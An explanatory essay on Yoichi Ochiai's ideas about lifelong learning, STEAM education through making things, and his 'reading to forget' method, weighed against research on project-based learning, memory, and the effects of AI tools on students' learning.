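# Yoichi Ochiai on education and lifelong learning for an age of AI

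## Why Ochiai says learning must last from age 0 to 100

Yoichi Ochiai (落合陽一, born 1987) is a Japanese media artist and computer scientist who writes for the general public about how people should learn when computers do more of the work. His main book on the subject, from 2018, covers learning from age 0 to 100, and another, from 2022, is about reading. He has returned to the theme in lectures and interviews up to 2026. Roughly, he thinks that what people learn at school no longer lasts them a lifetime, so school should leave them wanting to learn more.

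Ochiai is a professor at the University of Tsukuba and also holds a post at the University of Tokyo. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Yoichi Ochiai*, he founded and runs Pixie Dust Technologies, a company that turns research on sound, light and touch into products, including aids for hearing and sight. As an artist he has won the Prix Ars Electronica, a major award for digital art, and he was one of the producers of the 2025 world exposition in Osaka. He also advises Japanese government bodies on intellectual property, digital reform and a research programme called Moonshot. These jobs overlap. *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* (Tanabe, 2019), a paper on jobs and AI that quotes Ochiai's books at length, reports that he resigned his post at Tsukuba in December 2017 and returned under a scheme in which his own company pays his salary. Ochiai wrote that this also lets him pay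 the students who work in his laboratory. His latest work is his first novel, which an AI wrote after training on 350 million characters of his personal data, according to Real Sound's *1文字も書いていない？* (2026) ("Not a single character written?").

### Digital nature

Ochiai's advice on education rests on his picture of where computing is going. He expects a world he calls digital nature, in which computation is so widespread that people can no longer tell whether an object is material or virtual, or whether they are talking to a human or a machine. He coined the phrase as a name for his laboratory. Ochiai (2017), *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From the ubiquitous to digital nature"), a column in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, describes digital nature as the stage after ubiquitous computing, the older idea that computers would spread into everyday objects. Continued development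 of virtual reality, connected devices and AI would bring it about. Ochiai expects people to then stop putting humans at the centre, in favour of a hybrid of human and machine.

Most of the column is about laboratory work, such as laser and ultrasound images that people can feel, or wood that lets light through, and none of it is about schools. But he had connected such work with education earlier. The Digital Nature laboratory's *MEDIA PRESENTATION* page lists an April 2015 talk called "The century of magic and education". The "century of magic" is his name for the present century, in which computers have turned everyday things into black boxes whose workings users cannot see.

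In *Digital Nature*, another 2018 book, which Tanabe quotes, Ochiai explains what this means for schools. He writes that modern education has cut people into regular blocks because society could only stack blocks. A computer can use a statistical model of the standard case to work out how far each person departs from it, then allow for the difference, so nobody has to trim the person to fit. He compares this to stacking apples and bananas as they are, and calls it the essence of AI. Tanabe likes the idea but doubts that it describes any existing classroom. He thinks that putting devices into schools does not achieve it, and that teachers would first need to learn a good deal about how to use AI in practice to bring out differences between students.

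### From longer lives to the will to learn

In December 2018, Shogakukan published a 207-page book on lifelong learning, Ochiai (2018), *0才から100才まで学び続けなくてはならない時代を生きる学ぶ人と育てる人のための教科書*, or "a textbook for people who learn and people who raise them, living in an age when we must keep learning from 0 to 100". According to a library summary, the book starts by asking how, if lives last a hundred years, we can bring up people who keep the will to learn after they enter society. According to the same summary, Ochiai uses questions and answers to explain the state of education reform and how the abilities people will need are changing. He then uses examples from practice to show how to learn four elements that everyone should acquire.

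Parents had reason to ask questions at the time, because programming was to become compulsory in Japanese primary schools from April 2020 and a new common university entrance examination was due in January 2021. The book's title mentions both learners and those who raise them, and since the learning continues to age 100, a parent who picks up the book for a child's sake belongs to both groups.

The summary gives the first and last steps of the argument, that people live longer and that schooling should therefore produce people who still want to learn after it ends. The steps between come from *Digital Nature*. Reading the two books as one argument is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since they date from the same year and address the same worry.

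Ochiai traces uniform schooling to industrial society, which managed workers by the hour and needed people who could work steadily alongside machines in large factories. He says Japanese schools still train students to work this way. But machines are now taking over uniform work, so people have to create value by finding and solving problems that machines cannot standardize.

Ochiai also argues that the old way of learning, memorizing a large amount of information, is gradually ceasing to work because knowledge now loses its market value quickly. The internet speeds this up because anyone with some grounding can use it to learn an advanced skill quickly, and skills that many people can learn quickly don't stay scarce. So people have to keep updating what they know, and should plan on having more than one kind of expert work (his career advice builds on this).

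In the same passage, Ochiai writes that technology already advances faster than people learn. If that's true, no amount of updating lets anyone catch up, and it isn't obvious why a fifty-year-old should try. He replies that the means of learning have become so good that a beginner can start at any time and still reach a certain level. This gives people a reason to keep learning, but it makes the willingness to be a beginner again more important than what they already know. That would explain why the 2018 textbook opens with the will to learn rather than a list of subjects.

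Ochiai also says that mental load now tires people who work with their heads more than long hours do, and that managing stress has become more important than managing time. Lifelong learning adds to that load. He may have an answer, perhaps that enjoyable learning is less tiring, but the passages Tanabe quotes do not include it.

### The hundred-year life and the forecasts of 2018

The phrase "100-year life" was widely used in Japan when the textbook appeared. It came from *The 100-Year Life* by Lynda Gratton and Andrew Scott of London Business School. The book sold very well in Japanese as *Life Shift*. The government set up a council on the subject in 2017 and invited Gratton to speak to it. She argued that people have to start preparing for a long working life in youth, and that governments can help but individuals are responsible for how they choose to live. Some academics wanted a more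 collective approach. Makino (2020) proposed a society made up of countless "small societies" that people organise through learning, in *Inventing the new concept of 'learning'*.

Japanese readers soon linked longevity to automation. In a February blog post, *Can we plan for an age in which people live to 100?*, Nakamura (2018) called Gratton and Scott's book an instruction manual and considered what it implied about information technology and AI. Nakamura attributed the changes the book foresees, such as the sharing economy and the blending of work with leisure, to computerisation and automation.

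Ochiai's argument needs both longer lives and automation, but automation matters more. If people lived to 100 and technology stood still, what they learned at twenty would serve them for sixty years, and a long life would be no reason to go back to studying. If technology moved fast, workers would have to relearn their trades in mid-career even with ordinary lifespans. Longer lives prolong the need to relearn that automation creates. The argument therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the forecasts of automation were.

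The forecasts differed wildly. Tanabe goes through those that were current in 2018:

- In 2013 Michael Osborne of Oxford and a colleague estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years. Most work in transport and logistics would go.
- The Nomura Research Institute, working with Osborne, put the figure for Japan at about half.
- German-led researchers got 9% for the United States. They split each job into its tasks and asked which of those a machine could do, and few jobs turned out to consist of such tasks alone.
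- The Mitsubishi Research Institute expected Japan to have too many clerical and production workers by 2030 and to be short of 1.7 million specialists.

Tanabe also cites a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* who compared the rival estimates and concluded that nobody knows how many jobs will be lost.

The gap between 47% and 9% weakens Ochiai's argument less than it might seem to. If whole jobs vanish, the people in them need a new occupation once, but if tasks vanish from jobs that survive, nearly everyone has to relearn part of their work, probably more than once. The second case is closer to what he describes. Tanabe also reads the evidence this way, and holds that the content of work will change in most workplaces whatever happens to the number of jobs.

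Osborne's twenty-year forecast runs until 2033, but so far Japan has not had mass job losses. The share of people in work there has risen over the past decade, including among the over-60s. The forecasters also misjudged which work would be automated first, since an AI has written Ochiai's novel while people still drive Japan's lorries.

### Who still wants to learn

The last step is about motivation. A school can be told to produce graduates who want to learn, but it may not be able to do so, and the adults of 2018 were not an encouraging example. Two months before the textbook came out, Jun Nakahara, a professor at Rikkyo University, gave a public lecture on how working adults learn. In *人生100年時代の働く大人の学び方*, Nakahara (2018) joked that ordinary employees who are told they should study will reply, "Huh? What did you just say?" In his account, they have a job and can do it, and they think learning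 means qualifications, school and memorising. This is a lecturer's impression, played for laughs, but it fits Ochiai's complaint, because people who know learning only as cramming have little reason to want more of it.

The sociologist Takehiko Kariya raises a harder problem. He has argued that in Japan the will to study itself differs by family background. If he is right, the quality that Ochiai wants schools to cultivate is one that children already bring with them in unequal amounts. An economy that rewards continual learning would then reward the children who were ahead to begin with, and would do so for eighty years instead of twelve. (That extension is an inference from Kariya's argument. He did not put it forward as a reply to Ochiai.)

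The education ministry's GIGA School programme, which gives each pupil a device, has moved on to using AI to fit lessons to the individual. This is close to what Ochiai hoped for in 2018 with his apples and bananas. Kariya (2026), in *〈教育DXの盲点〉AIを学校教育に活用するとき､本当に問うべきことが置き去りにされている*, a magazine column, doubts that it will work as intended. He writes that officials assume AI makes learning more efficient, and he asks whether efficiency will build the "power to learn" that they say they want. He thinks Japan is too busy catching up with other countries to notice that some of them have begun to control the side effects. The European Union, for example, requires large platforms to protect children and has started to look at the risks of chatbots. Kariya is arguing with the ministry, not with Ochiai, but his doubt also applies to Ochiai's hope, because a system that adjusts to every pupil might teach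 this year's material very well and still leave the pupil less able to learn without the system.

Ochiai replies with advice to the individual. In *Digital Nature* he separates what a person should do, because the times call for it, from what a person wants to do. People who mix up the two, he says, end up not knowing what they want. He suggests that people stop searching for themselves, take a risk on something that needs doing now, and let a sense of who they are form afterwards out of what they have done. He also advises pursuing strengths and dealing with weaknesses by changing one's surroundings. So someone can begin without much motivation, and the interest may follow.

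This is psychologically plausible, and it makes learning depend less on the will to learn. It is a weaker answer to Kariya, because taking risks and changing one's surroundings cost money and are easier for people whose families can support them if they fail. Tanabe, who admires the book, reads these pages as a stern doctrine of personal responsibility, in which the means to learn are available, so those who do not start now have only themselves to blame.

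Ochiai expects society to divide into two groups. Some people will live on a basic income or something like it and do a few hours of simple work under the direction of machines. Others will use machines to create new things, in a way of life he compares to venture capital. The first group could get by without lifelong learning, so it wouldn't be quite true that everyone must learn from 0 to 100. The will to learn would help decide which group a person ends up in, and if Kariya is right about where that will comes from, much would depend on family background. Tanabe finds the division too simple and fears that it overlooks inequality and the needs of old people. His own proposals give institutions more of the responsibility. He wants more practical vocational education before people start work, and retraining schemes that settle who pays and protect employees' positions in the company. He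 would also bring retired staff back as specialists.

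## Learning science and art together by making things

The four elements of Ochiai's 2018 textbook are his answer to the question of what to learn. They are also his own version of STEAM, teaching that joins science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics around shared problems. Ochiai himself works by building things, and the World Economic Forum profile describes him as treating "philosophical propositions as things to be built". His advice to learners also favours making things, whether working objects, programs or artworks.

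### What the A stands for

The term STEAM comes from the United States. Hidaka and Shinozaki's *STEAM 教育* traces one line of its history to a framework that Georgette Yakman, a technology educator in Virginia, proposed in 2006. In her 2008 diagram, the five subjects are at the bottom, two broader areas, STEM and "A", are above them, and STEAM is at the top, joining the two. Yakman's "arts" already included the liberal arts as well as painting and music.

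Kyoto University's *STEAM教育とは* ("What is STEAM education?") quotes an even broader definition from Japan's education ministry, in which the A covers art, culture, daily life, economics, law, politics and ethics. The ministry wants pupils to use what they learn in each subject to find and solve real problems, whether they lean towards the sciences or the humanities. Its reason, much like Ochiai's, is that AI and connected devices are changing society quickly. But this definition is so broad that STEAM includes almost everything schools teach, and a lesson on drone law would qualify even if pupils made no art.

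Kawasaki, in *STEAM ≠ STEM ＋ A*, complains that educators are confused about what to teach as STEAM and why, and above all about the A. He proposes that the A gives the other four subjects their purpose, rather than being a fifth subject of the same rank. The confusion shows up in classrooms too. The University of Tokyo's *「STEAM教育ならでは」の授業を開発する* (2022) ("Developing a lesson that is unique to STEAM education") describes a research group that looked at leading examples from the United States, South Korea and China. Some were science or engineering lessons in which the arts had no clear role.

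A project by Sachiko Nakajima, a jazz pianist who won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, avoids this problem. According to the Government of Japan's *Combining STEAM Education* (2022), her students programmed animations so that children who are hard of hearing could experience handbell music. The music gave the students a reason to write the program.

### The four elements

The library summary of Ochiai's textbook mentions the four elements without naming them. They are usually given as language, physics, mathematics and art. Unlike STEAM, this list includes language and omits technology and engineering as separate subjects, presumably because a learner who makes things picks them up along the way.

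In an essay of December 2025, written after the Osaka exposition closed, Ochiai explains how he sees computing, science and art. He does not go through the four elements there, so matching his remarks to them, as here, is an inference:

- Language: he observes that anyone with a large language model can now call up expert knowledge at once. That person still has to describe a problem precisely and notice when an answer misses the point, so the learner practises explaining things.
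- Physics: his research connects the information inside a computer with the matter outside it. To make his mid-air images he used sound to hold up particles, or very short laser pulses to make points of light. Programming alone would not have got him there. The learner practises asking why a thing behaves as it does.
- Mathematics: he came to feel that nature is computation and computation is nature. Mathematics is what lets a learner describe a moving object and a program in the same terms, by measuring the one and writing the other.
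- Art: he thinks that the modern age cut art and scholarship into ever smaller fields, and that computers will loosen the boundaries and bring the pieces back into everyday life. The learner practises deciding what is worth making and whether it came out well, which is close to the job that Kawasaki gives the A.

The essay also suggests that his dislike of boundaries comes from having played with computers since early childhood. He used them for pictures, music and communication without thinking of these as different subjects. He writes that the computer was his sandbox, concert hall and laboratory.

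### One small machine

Few families could have followed this advice in 1990, because the parts cost too much and took an engineer to use. A 2025 column in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan describes how that changed. In 2005, five people in Italy started Arduino, a project to let students who are not engineers build electronic devices simply and cheaply. The first Maker Faire, a festival for people who build things at home, was held in San Francisco in 2006, and 3D printers that individuals could afford came in 2009. The column links STEM and STEAM teaching to the same movement.

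One illustration, which does not come from Ochiai, is a drawing machine that costs a few hundred yen. A girl turns a plastic cup upside down and tapes on three felt-tip pens as legs. She fixes a small motor on top with its shaft pointing up, and sticks a lump of clay to the shaft, off centre. When she switches on the motor, the cup shudders across the paper and draws loops.

First she has to explain it to someone who hasn't seen it. "It shakes because of the motor" isn't enough, since a motor with no clay on it hardly shakes. She needs to distinguish the motor's turning from the clay's lopsidedness, and she may find that she hadn't understood why it shakes.

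That brings her to the physics. To keep the clay moving in a circle, the shaft must constantly pull it inwards, and the clay pulls back just as hard. This pulls the cup sideways, in a direction that keeps rotating. The force is F = mrω², where m is the mass of the clay, r its distance from the shaft and ω the speed of rotation. The cup slides when this force exceeds the friction between the pens and the paper.

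She can now predict how fast the motor must turn before the cup starts to move. Suppose that the whole machine weighs 100 grams, the pens grip with a force of about 0.3 newtons, and 5 grams of clay sit 1 centimetre from the shaft. The formula gives a starting speed of about 12 turns a second, and below that the cup only buzzes. If she moves the clay out to 2 centimetres, the starting speed drops to nearly 9. She will probably guess 6, half the original speed, because she has overlooked that the formula squares the speed. She can test the prediction by programming a controller board to speed the motor up step by step. If the cup starts moving at 11 instead, she can look for the reason, perhaps a pen that has dried out.

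Some of the drawings will be better than others, and she has to say why, and whether she wants neat rings or a tangle. If she wants the tangle, she has to change the clay, the pens or the program, and this time she has her own reason for doing the physics.

An AI model could write the program and the explanation for her in seconds, and might well diagnose the pen from a photograph. But if she let it, she would miss making the wrong guess about the 6 turns, which is probably the most instructive moment of the afternoon.

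Plenty of people build things by trial and error, but the work of Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offers a reason for her to learn the formula too. He is writing about the Industrial Revolution, not schools. Osamu Saito summarises his argument in a column in *Highlight 107* (2026), the magazine of RIETI, a Japanese government institute for economic research. Mokyr separates knowledge of how nature behaves from knowledge of how to do a particular thing. Earlier ages also had great inventions, but each was a one-off. In eighteenth-century Britain, scholars began to mix with manufacturers and amateur inventors at clubs such as Birmingham's Lunar Society. Science then improved technique, technique raised new questions for science, and the improvements kept coming. Similarly, a child who understands why the cup works, rather than getting it to work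 by luck, can use that knowledge to build the next machine.

### The body, and the pavilion of mirrors

The girl with the cup also feels it shake in her hand before she can describe what it is doing. Ochiai considers this kind of experience important. On 14 July 2025 he lectured at RIETI on the education of the future. The announcement, RIETI's *Exploring Education of the Future* (2025), said he would discuss how AI and virtual reality change the way people learn and think, and why the body and the senses matter in learning. His examples were to come from media art, research on how people use computers, and null², his pavilion at the Osaka exposition.

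One reason for the emphasis follows from his "century of magic", whose people Ochiai compares in the December essay to the first humans who had fire. Screens hide causes especially well, because everything that happens behind the glass looks equally effortless. A thing that you can hold, drop and burn your finger on gives more away. (He does not draw this conclusion himself in the essay, where he seems quite happy to live among magic.)

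null² was his largest attempt to build such an experience. The name joins "null", the programmer's word for a value that does not exist, with the Buddhist idea of emptiness. Mirrors covered the pavilion inside and out, and the outer skin changed shape as it reflected the surroundings. Inside, a system scanned visitors' bodies and made three-dimensional doubles from the scans, and the visitors then talked with their own doubles. Ochiai writes that people left off being an audience and began to ask what it means to be alive. He watched this day after day, until his team held a funeral for the pavilion on the last day, 13 October 2025.

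A talking copy of yourself is a more forceful introduction to digital nature than a definition, and it may have started an interest for some visitors. But it is an incomplete example of learning by making, because Ochiai's team were the ones who had to combine robotics, architecture, acoustics, video and software. Visitors saw only the finished work, which must have been one more black box to most of them.

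His laboratory is a better example. He writes that he and his students there move between the tea ceremony, music, programming and electronics, and he expects art and science to mix until nobody separates them. He also thinks that awakening joy in culture will become an important function of universities. He offers no measure of what the students learn this way, and they are university students who chose to work with him, so their success would be weak evidence that the approach would work in an ordinary class of ten-year-olds.

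For something nearer to an ordinary class, The University of Tokyo group designed a lesson on touch. Children first try to convey shapes and ideas to each other using only their bodies and the sense of touch. They then program a small computer to make a device that sends touch over a distance. The group's point is that messages and video calls are so convenient that people find it hard to imagine any other way of communicating, and a child who has just tried to describe a triangle on someone's back can imagine one. The lesson has an artistic question at its centre and needs engineering to answer it. (Makeblock, which makes the computer, paid for the research.)

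### Whether it works

Makiko Nakamuro, an education economist at Keio University, was the commentator at the RIETI lecture. She became well known in Japan for a book urging parents and schools to judge teaching by data. Ochiai's own projects provide very little such data, so the evidence has to come from other people's projects.

The best-known advocate of creative making is Mitchel Resnick of the MIT Media Lab, whose group developed the children's programming language Scratch. In NIRA's *Creativity Will Be Essential for Children in the Age of AI* (2024), a collection of short essays from a Japanese think tank, he says that children become creative through projects, passion, peers and play. They imagine something, create it, play with it, share it, reflect on it and begin again, with adults helping mostly at the reflecting stage. Ochiai also emphasizes passion, and his child-rearing book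 of March 2025 is about turning what a child likes into a lifelong strength. But Resnick lets children choose what to learn according to their interests, whereas Ochiai also has a list of things they should learn. A child who loves animation and avoids physics would meet Resnick's standard but only half of Ochiai's.

They would have to measure success differently, too. Resnick has given up on traditional quantitative tests of creative thinking and prefers to document the variety of a child's projects over time. This is reasonable for creativity, but a teacher cannot tell from a folder of varied projects whether the child understands friction. Suzuki (2025), a computer scientist at Nagoya University, lists assessment among the open problems of STEAM, along with how to join knowledge from different fields. He suggests teaching algorithms, broadly defined as ordered steps that change the state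 of something, as common ground between the sciences and the arts.

In ordinary school learning, most controlled comparisons favour projects over conventional teaching. *A study of the impact of project-based learning on student learning effects* (Zhang and Ma, 2023) pooled 66 experiments and quasi-experiments. Students who learned through projects did better than those in conventional classes by 0.44 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student to about the 67th percentile. The gains were larger in engineering and laboratory courses than in theory courses, which fits Ochiai's emphasis on making things. The overall figure is probably too high, because studies without random assignment tend to overstate the benefits of a new method, and enthusiasts often do the teaching.

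A large randomised trial found a smaller but more trustworthy effect. In *Assessing the Effect of Project-Based Learning on Science Learning in Elementary Schools*, Krajcik, Schneider, Miller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 46 Michigan schools to a project-based science course or their usual teaching. The 2,371 pupils were third graders, aged eight or nine. In one unit, pupils design moving toys that other children could build, a task much like the scribbling cup. Pupils in the project schools scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a science test and reported more reflection and collaboration. An English trial with 11- and 12-year-olds, reported to the Education Endowment Foundation in 2016, found no clear effect on literacy and some sign that poorer pupils had fallen behind, but so many project schools dropped out that it is hard to conclude much.

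An old objection to all this is that beginners learn more when someone simply explains things to them. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark made this argument in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006). People can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who has to search for a solution uses up that capacity and has little left for learning, whereas an expert recognises familiar patterns and has capacity left to explore.

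Klahr and Nigam (2004) studied how children learn a skill that the girl with the cup needs, changing one thing at a time. They had 112 third- and fourth-graders experiment with balls and ramps. Some children got an explanation with good and bad examples, while the others went on designing experiments by themselves. Among those who got the explanation, 77% mastered the skill, compared with 23% of the others. The children who worked it out alone did not understand it more deeply. When the researchers later asked the children to judge other pupils' science posters, those who had mastered the skill did equally well whichever way they had learned it.

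This is consistent with the Michigan result, because the teachers there guided the children, using a planned course they had been trained to teach. The evidence against learning by making things applies only to making them without help. The sensible order for the cup would be to build it, have a lesson on changing one thing at a time, and then experiment.

Not all Japanese advice agrees. In the NIRA collection, Hitoshi Nakagawa of the Open University of Japan tells conscientious teachers to interfere less and to be "unkind" in a good sense, so that children think for themselves. With beginners, that could easily produce the 23%. Izumi Aikawa, an education writer, describes the opposite failure, in which teachers who lack confidence follow a set format and the children feel they are only doing what the teacher wants. A good project needs a teacher who can explain the physics and then let the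 children work on their own, and Aikawa says too few teachers can teach with digital tools at all. Nanako Ishido of Keio University adds that Japanese schools use digital technology much less for creating (30%) than for learning (60%).

None of these trials tests Ochiai's most distinctive advice, that science and art belong together. The Michigan pupils might have learned just as much about forces from toys made without any thought for how they looked. In *Art for Art's Sake?* (2013), a review of research on arts education for the OECD, Winner, Goldstein and Vincent-Lancrin found that music lessons and classroom drama bring some benefits outside the arts, but they found little evidence that the visual arts improve results in other subjects. They concluded that the arts deserve their place in school for their own sake. Ochiai could easily accept that, since he talks far more about the joy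 of living than about test scores. But a parent who signs a child up for art in the hope of better marks in physics will probably be disappointed.

Almost all of this evidence comes from schools and universities, while Ochiai is advising people up to the age of 100. Adults know more about their own field, so they need less explanation there and can learn a lot by tinkering. But Ochiai also wants them to keep moving into new fields. A fifty-year-old engineer who takes up ceramics is as much a beginner as the girl with the cup, and will need someone to explain how clay behaves.

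## Reading in order to forget

Ochiai doesn't mind if people forget most of what they read in a book. In November 2022, PHP published his *忘れる読書* (roughly "Reading to forget"), a 237-page paperback that Japan's National Diet Library files under methods of reading. According to the summary in the library's catalogue, Ochiai introduces many of the books that formed his way of thinking, explains their contents and how he interprets them, and teaches his own method of reading. The aim is "true" *kyōyō* for the digital age. *Kyōyō* is the broad cultivation expected of an educated person, and it has often meant being able to quote the classics. Judging by the title, Ochiai wants people to become cultivated in this sense without having to memorize what they read.

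ChatGPT came out in the same month as the book, so his first readers could rely on search engines but mostly did not have AI models.

### The method

Ochiai reportedly calls what should stay in the memory a "hook", a loose sense of what a book was about that is enough to look up the details. The word is missing from the library's summary, so both the wording and its place in this book rest on second-hand reports. Pieced together from that remark, the title and the summary, the method has five steps:

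1. Choose books that might change how you think.
2. Read the whole book for its argument or story, without trying to memorise it.
3. Let the names, dates, figures and exact wording go.
4. Keep the hook, which is roughly what the book was about and why it seemed to matter.
5. When something in your life or work reminds you of it, use the hook to search for the passage, read that again, and apply it.

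His art gives an idea of what can remain, though these examples come from his exhibitions and talks, not from the 2022 book. The ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi dreamed that he was a butterfly, and when he woke he could not tell whether he was a butterfly dreaming of being a man. Zhuangzi called such changes the "transformation of things", and Ochiai has borrowed the term for his digital nature, where people can't tell the material from the virtual either. His idea of a digital folk craft draws on Yanagi Sōetsu, who taught in the 1920s that the everyday bowls of anonymous craftsmen could be as beautiful as fine art. In both cases Ochiai works from a single image or idea, and anyone can look up the rest.

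To illustrate the steps, suppose a thirty-year-old designer reads *Fūshikaden*, a treatise on acting that the noh playwright Zeami wrote in the early fifteenth century. (The example is not Ochiai's.) Zeami describes an actor's training by age, from seven to past fifty. A boy of twelve charms everyone with his looks and voice, but Zeami calls this only the "flower of the moment", which will fade, and not the "true flower". Zeami's father performed at a shrine at fifty-two, about two weeks before he died. He left the showy parts to younger actors and did a few easy things, yet he outshone them all.

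Two years later she has forgotten the terms, the ages and the name of the shrine, but she remembers that an old noh master warned young actors not to trust their charm. When a new colleague wins a prize with his first project, she thinks of the book. She searches for "noh, young actor, charm that fades" and finds the title and the passage within a minute.

She had remembered only part of the passage. Zeami does warn an actor of about twenty-four who has beaten a famous rival that he won through novelty, but he then tells him to practise all the harder and to question the masters closely, which she had forgotten. From memory, she would have had a clever put-down for her colleague, but after rereading she has something useful to tell him. So the last step matters a good deal more than it seems to, because a hook can be wrong as well as vague, and a reader who is confident of the gist may not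 check.

An AI model could have told the designer about the two kinds of flower in one sentence. One reason to read the whole book anyway, inferred from the method, is that search engines and AI models answer questions people already have, and she had none about noh. She had to come across the idea first, and it probably stuck because of the old man at the shrine, whom a summary would leave out. Another reader would have remembered something else, which would suit Ochiai. He told Real Sound, in an interview about his AI-written novel, that individuality doesn't come out unless a person's life has some flavour to it.

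### How much harm forgetting does

People retain traces of some of what they forget. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much work it took to learn them again. After a month, relearning them still took about a fifth less effort than learning them the first time. The saving should be larger for a book that the reader understood on first reading.

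The experiment closest to the hook is the last of four in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. It concerns cognitive offloading, which means leaving remembering or thinking to a tool. Thirty-two students typed trivia statements into a computer and saw which of six folders each one was saved in. Afterwards they could recall 23% of the statements but name the right folder for 49%. They remembered where to look better than they remembered the statements, which is what Ochiai recommends.

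This support is weaker than it appears, though. Guessing among six folders would have scored 17%. More importantly, the researchers gave the students a cue by asking, for example, which folder held the fact about the ostrich. The designer has to think of the book that is relevant to a colleague's prize without a cue, and the experiment didn't measure that. She also may not bother to look. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in *Searching for Explanations* (2015) that people who had just searched the internet overrated how much they could explain unaided, even on unrelated topics.

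Retrieval practice, which means trying to recall something instead of reading it again, is a simple way to forget less. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had 120 students read short passages for seven minutes. The students then reread one passage and, for another, wrote down whatever they could remember. On a test five minutes later, rereading led to slightly better recall, with 81% of the ideas remembered against 75%. On a test a week later, it led to worse recall, with 42% against 56%. The students got no corrections on what they wrote down and didn't see that passage again, so the benefit must have come from the effort of recalling.

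Recall seems to help with more than detail, which matters because Ochiai could reply that he never wanted to keep 56% of the ideas in a passage. Karpicke and Blunt (2011) had students either practise recalling a science text or draw a diagram of how its ideas connect. A week later the students who had practised recall did about one and a half times as well, including on questions that required them to draw conclusions. Agarwal (2019) found that students later did better on harder questions if earlier quizzes had made them apply or judge the material, but not if the quizzes had only covered facts. This suggests that a reader can skip drilling names and dates but should practise recalling the argument, which suits Ochiai quite well.

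The method could use another step between reading and forgetting. The designer closes *Fūshikaden*, then spends ten minutes saying aloud what Zeami thought and what she would object to, and checking the parts she was unsure of. She might then have remembered the advice as well as the warning.

Forgetting has another drawback that she would not notice. What people already know affects how well they read the next book. Recht and Leslie (1988) gave 64 American pupils of about twelve to fourteen an account of half an inning of baseball. Weak readers who knew the game remembered and re-enacted it much better than strong readers who did not. Pupils could have looked up words like "bunt", but they would have followed the game slowly if they had to look up every third word. A reader who keeps only hooks may do fine in a field she already works in but struggle in a new one. That is awkward for Ochiai,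 because he wants people to keep entering new fields.

### Letting AI do the work

The best-known evidence that AI can harm learning comes from mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising over four ninety-minute sessions. One group had only their notes and textbooks. A second also had a GPT-4 chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a version that teachers had helped prepare, which included the solutions, common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

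While they had the tools, the students with plain chat solved 48% more than the textbook group, which had no AI, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. When everyone then sat an exam without any help, the tutor group did about the same as the textbook group, but the plain-chat group scored 17% lower. Many of the plain-chat students had just asked for the answers. They also didn't realise they had learned less.

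GPT-4 got about half of these problems wrong in 2023, and some of the students copied its mistakes. Today's models would get them right, which removes one source of harm and makes copying more tempting.

This result has little to do with reading in order to forget, though people often cite results like it against anyone who is relaxed about memory. The Turkish students never worked out the material in the first place, which is different from understanding it and later forgetting it. The girl with the drawing machine would have been in the same position if she had let an AI model write her program. To test Ochiai's method, researchers would have to follow people who read whole books and kept only the gist, and see years later how often they thought of the right book and what they did with it. Nobody appears to have done this.

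Two other studies deal more directly with reading, and both support his view that it shouldn't be skipped. Kreijkes, Kewenig, Kuvalja and colleagues (2025) had 405 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two history passages. Some used an AI model to help them understand, some took notes, and some did both. Three days later, the pupils who had taken notes, with or without AI, understood and remembered more than those who had only used the AI. Most pupils preferred the AI to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. All the pupils had the passage in front of them, so the difference came from what they did while reading.

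In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Melumad and Yun (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) had people learn about everyday topics, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI model's summary or ordinary web links. The participants then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the links had to put the material together themselves, and they wrote longer and more original advice than those who read the summary, even when the same facts were available to both groups. The experiments used web pages rather than books, but a reader has to do more of this work with a whole book than with a page of links.

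### Mutsumi Imai and living knowledge

Mutsumi Imai, a cognitive scientist and professor emerita at Keio University, studies how children learn language, the first of Ochiai's four elements. In *生成AI時代に求められることばの力と思考力* ("The command of language and thinking needed in the age of generative AI"), Imai (2026) tells a story that could have come from Ochiai's book. Someone at a library in Fukui asked for Haruki Murakami's *Tondemonaku Crystal* ("Outrageously Crystal"). No such novel exists, so the librarian suggested *Nantonaku, Crystal* ("Somehow, Crystal"), by Yasuo Tanaka, or *Almost Transparent Blue*, by Ryū Murakami.

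The reader had a poor hook, since both the title and the author were wrong, but it worked because the librarian knew the right titles and authors. Imai admires the librarian and calls this kind of reasoning abduction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring a likely explanation from incomplete evidence. Abduction often goes wrong, but without it doctors can't choose which tests to run and scientists can't form hypotheses.

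She gives a second example from the documentary *Pianomania*. A concert pianist asks for a "softer" sound, and the tuner draws on a large memory of past performances to work out what this pianist means by the word. Imai differs most clearly from Ochiai here, because she thinks good guesses draw on what the guesser already has in mind. On her view, a tuner who had forgotten the performances and kept only a hook to the recordings would be worse at the job.

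Ochiai could rightly answer that an AI model can now do the librarian's job. Imai holds that AI works by induction, extracting patterns from data to predict the next word, and in a companion essay of July 2026 she adds that it does not look for hidden causes of its own accord. That is out of date as a limit on what AI can do, since models now routinely find the cause of a program's fault by forming a guess and testing it. But her point about people doesn't depend on it. The reader in Fukui knew there was a book to ask for, whereas neither a librarian nor an AI model gets the chance to help people who don't know there is anything to ask.

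Ochiai and Imai are closer on forgetting than one might expect. In the July essay, Imai suggests that people came to reason by leaps because they can't store and process data as a computer does. If this hypothesis is right, limited memory helped shape human thinking. She does not want more cramming either. In *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用*, her slides for an education ministry panel, Imai (2024) argues that schools cannot teach all the knowledge people need, and might do better to help children become able to keep learning on their own. Her impression, from giving children a test she developed, is that about 70% of them have not mastered the current official curriculum.

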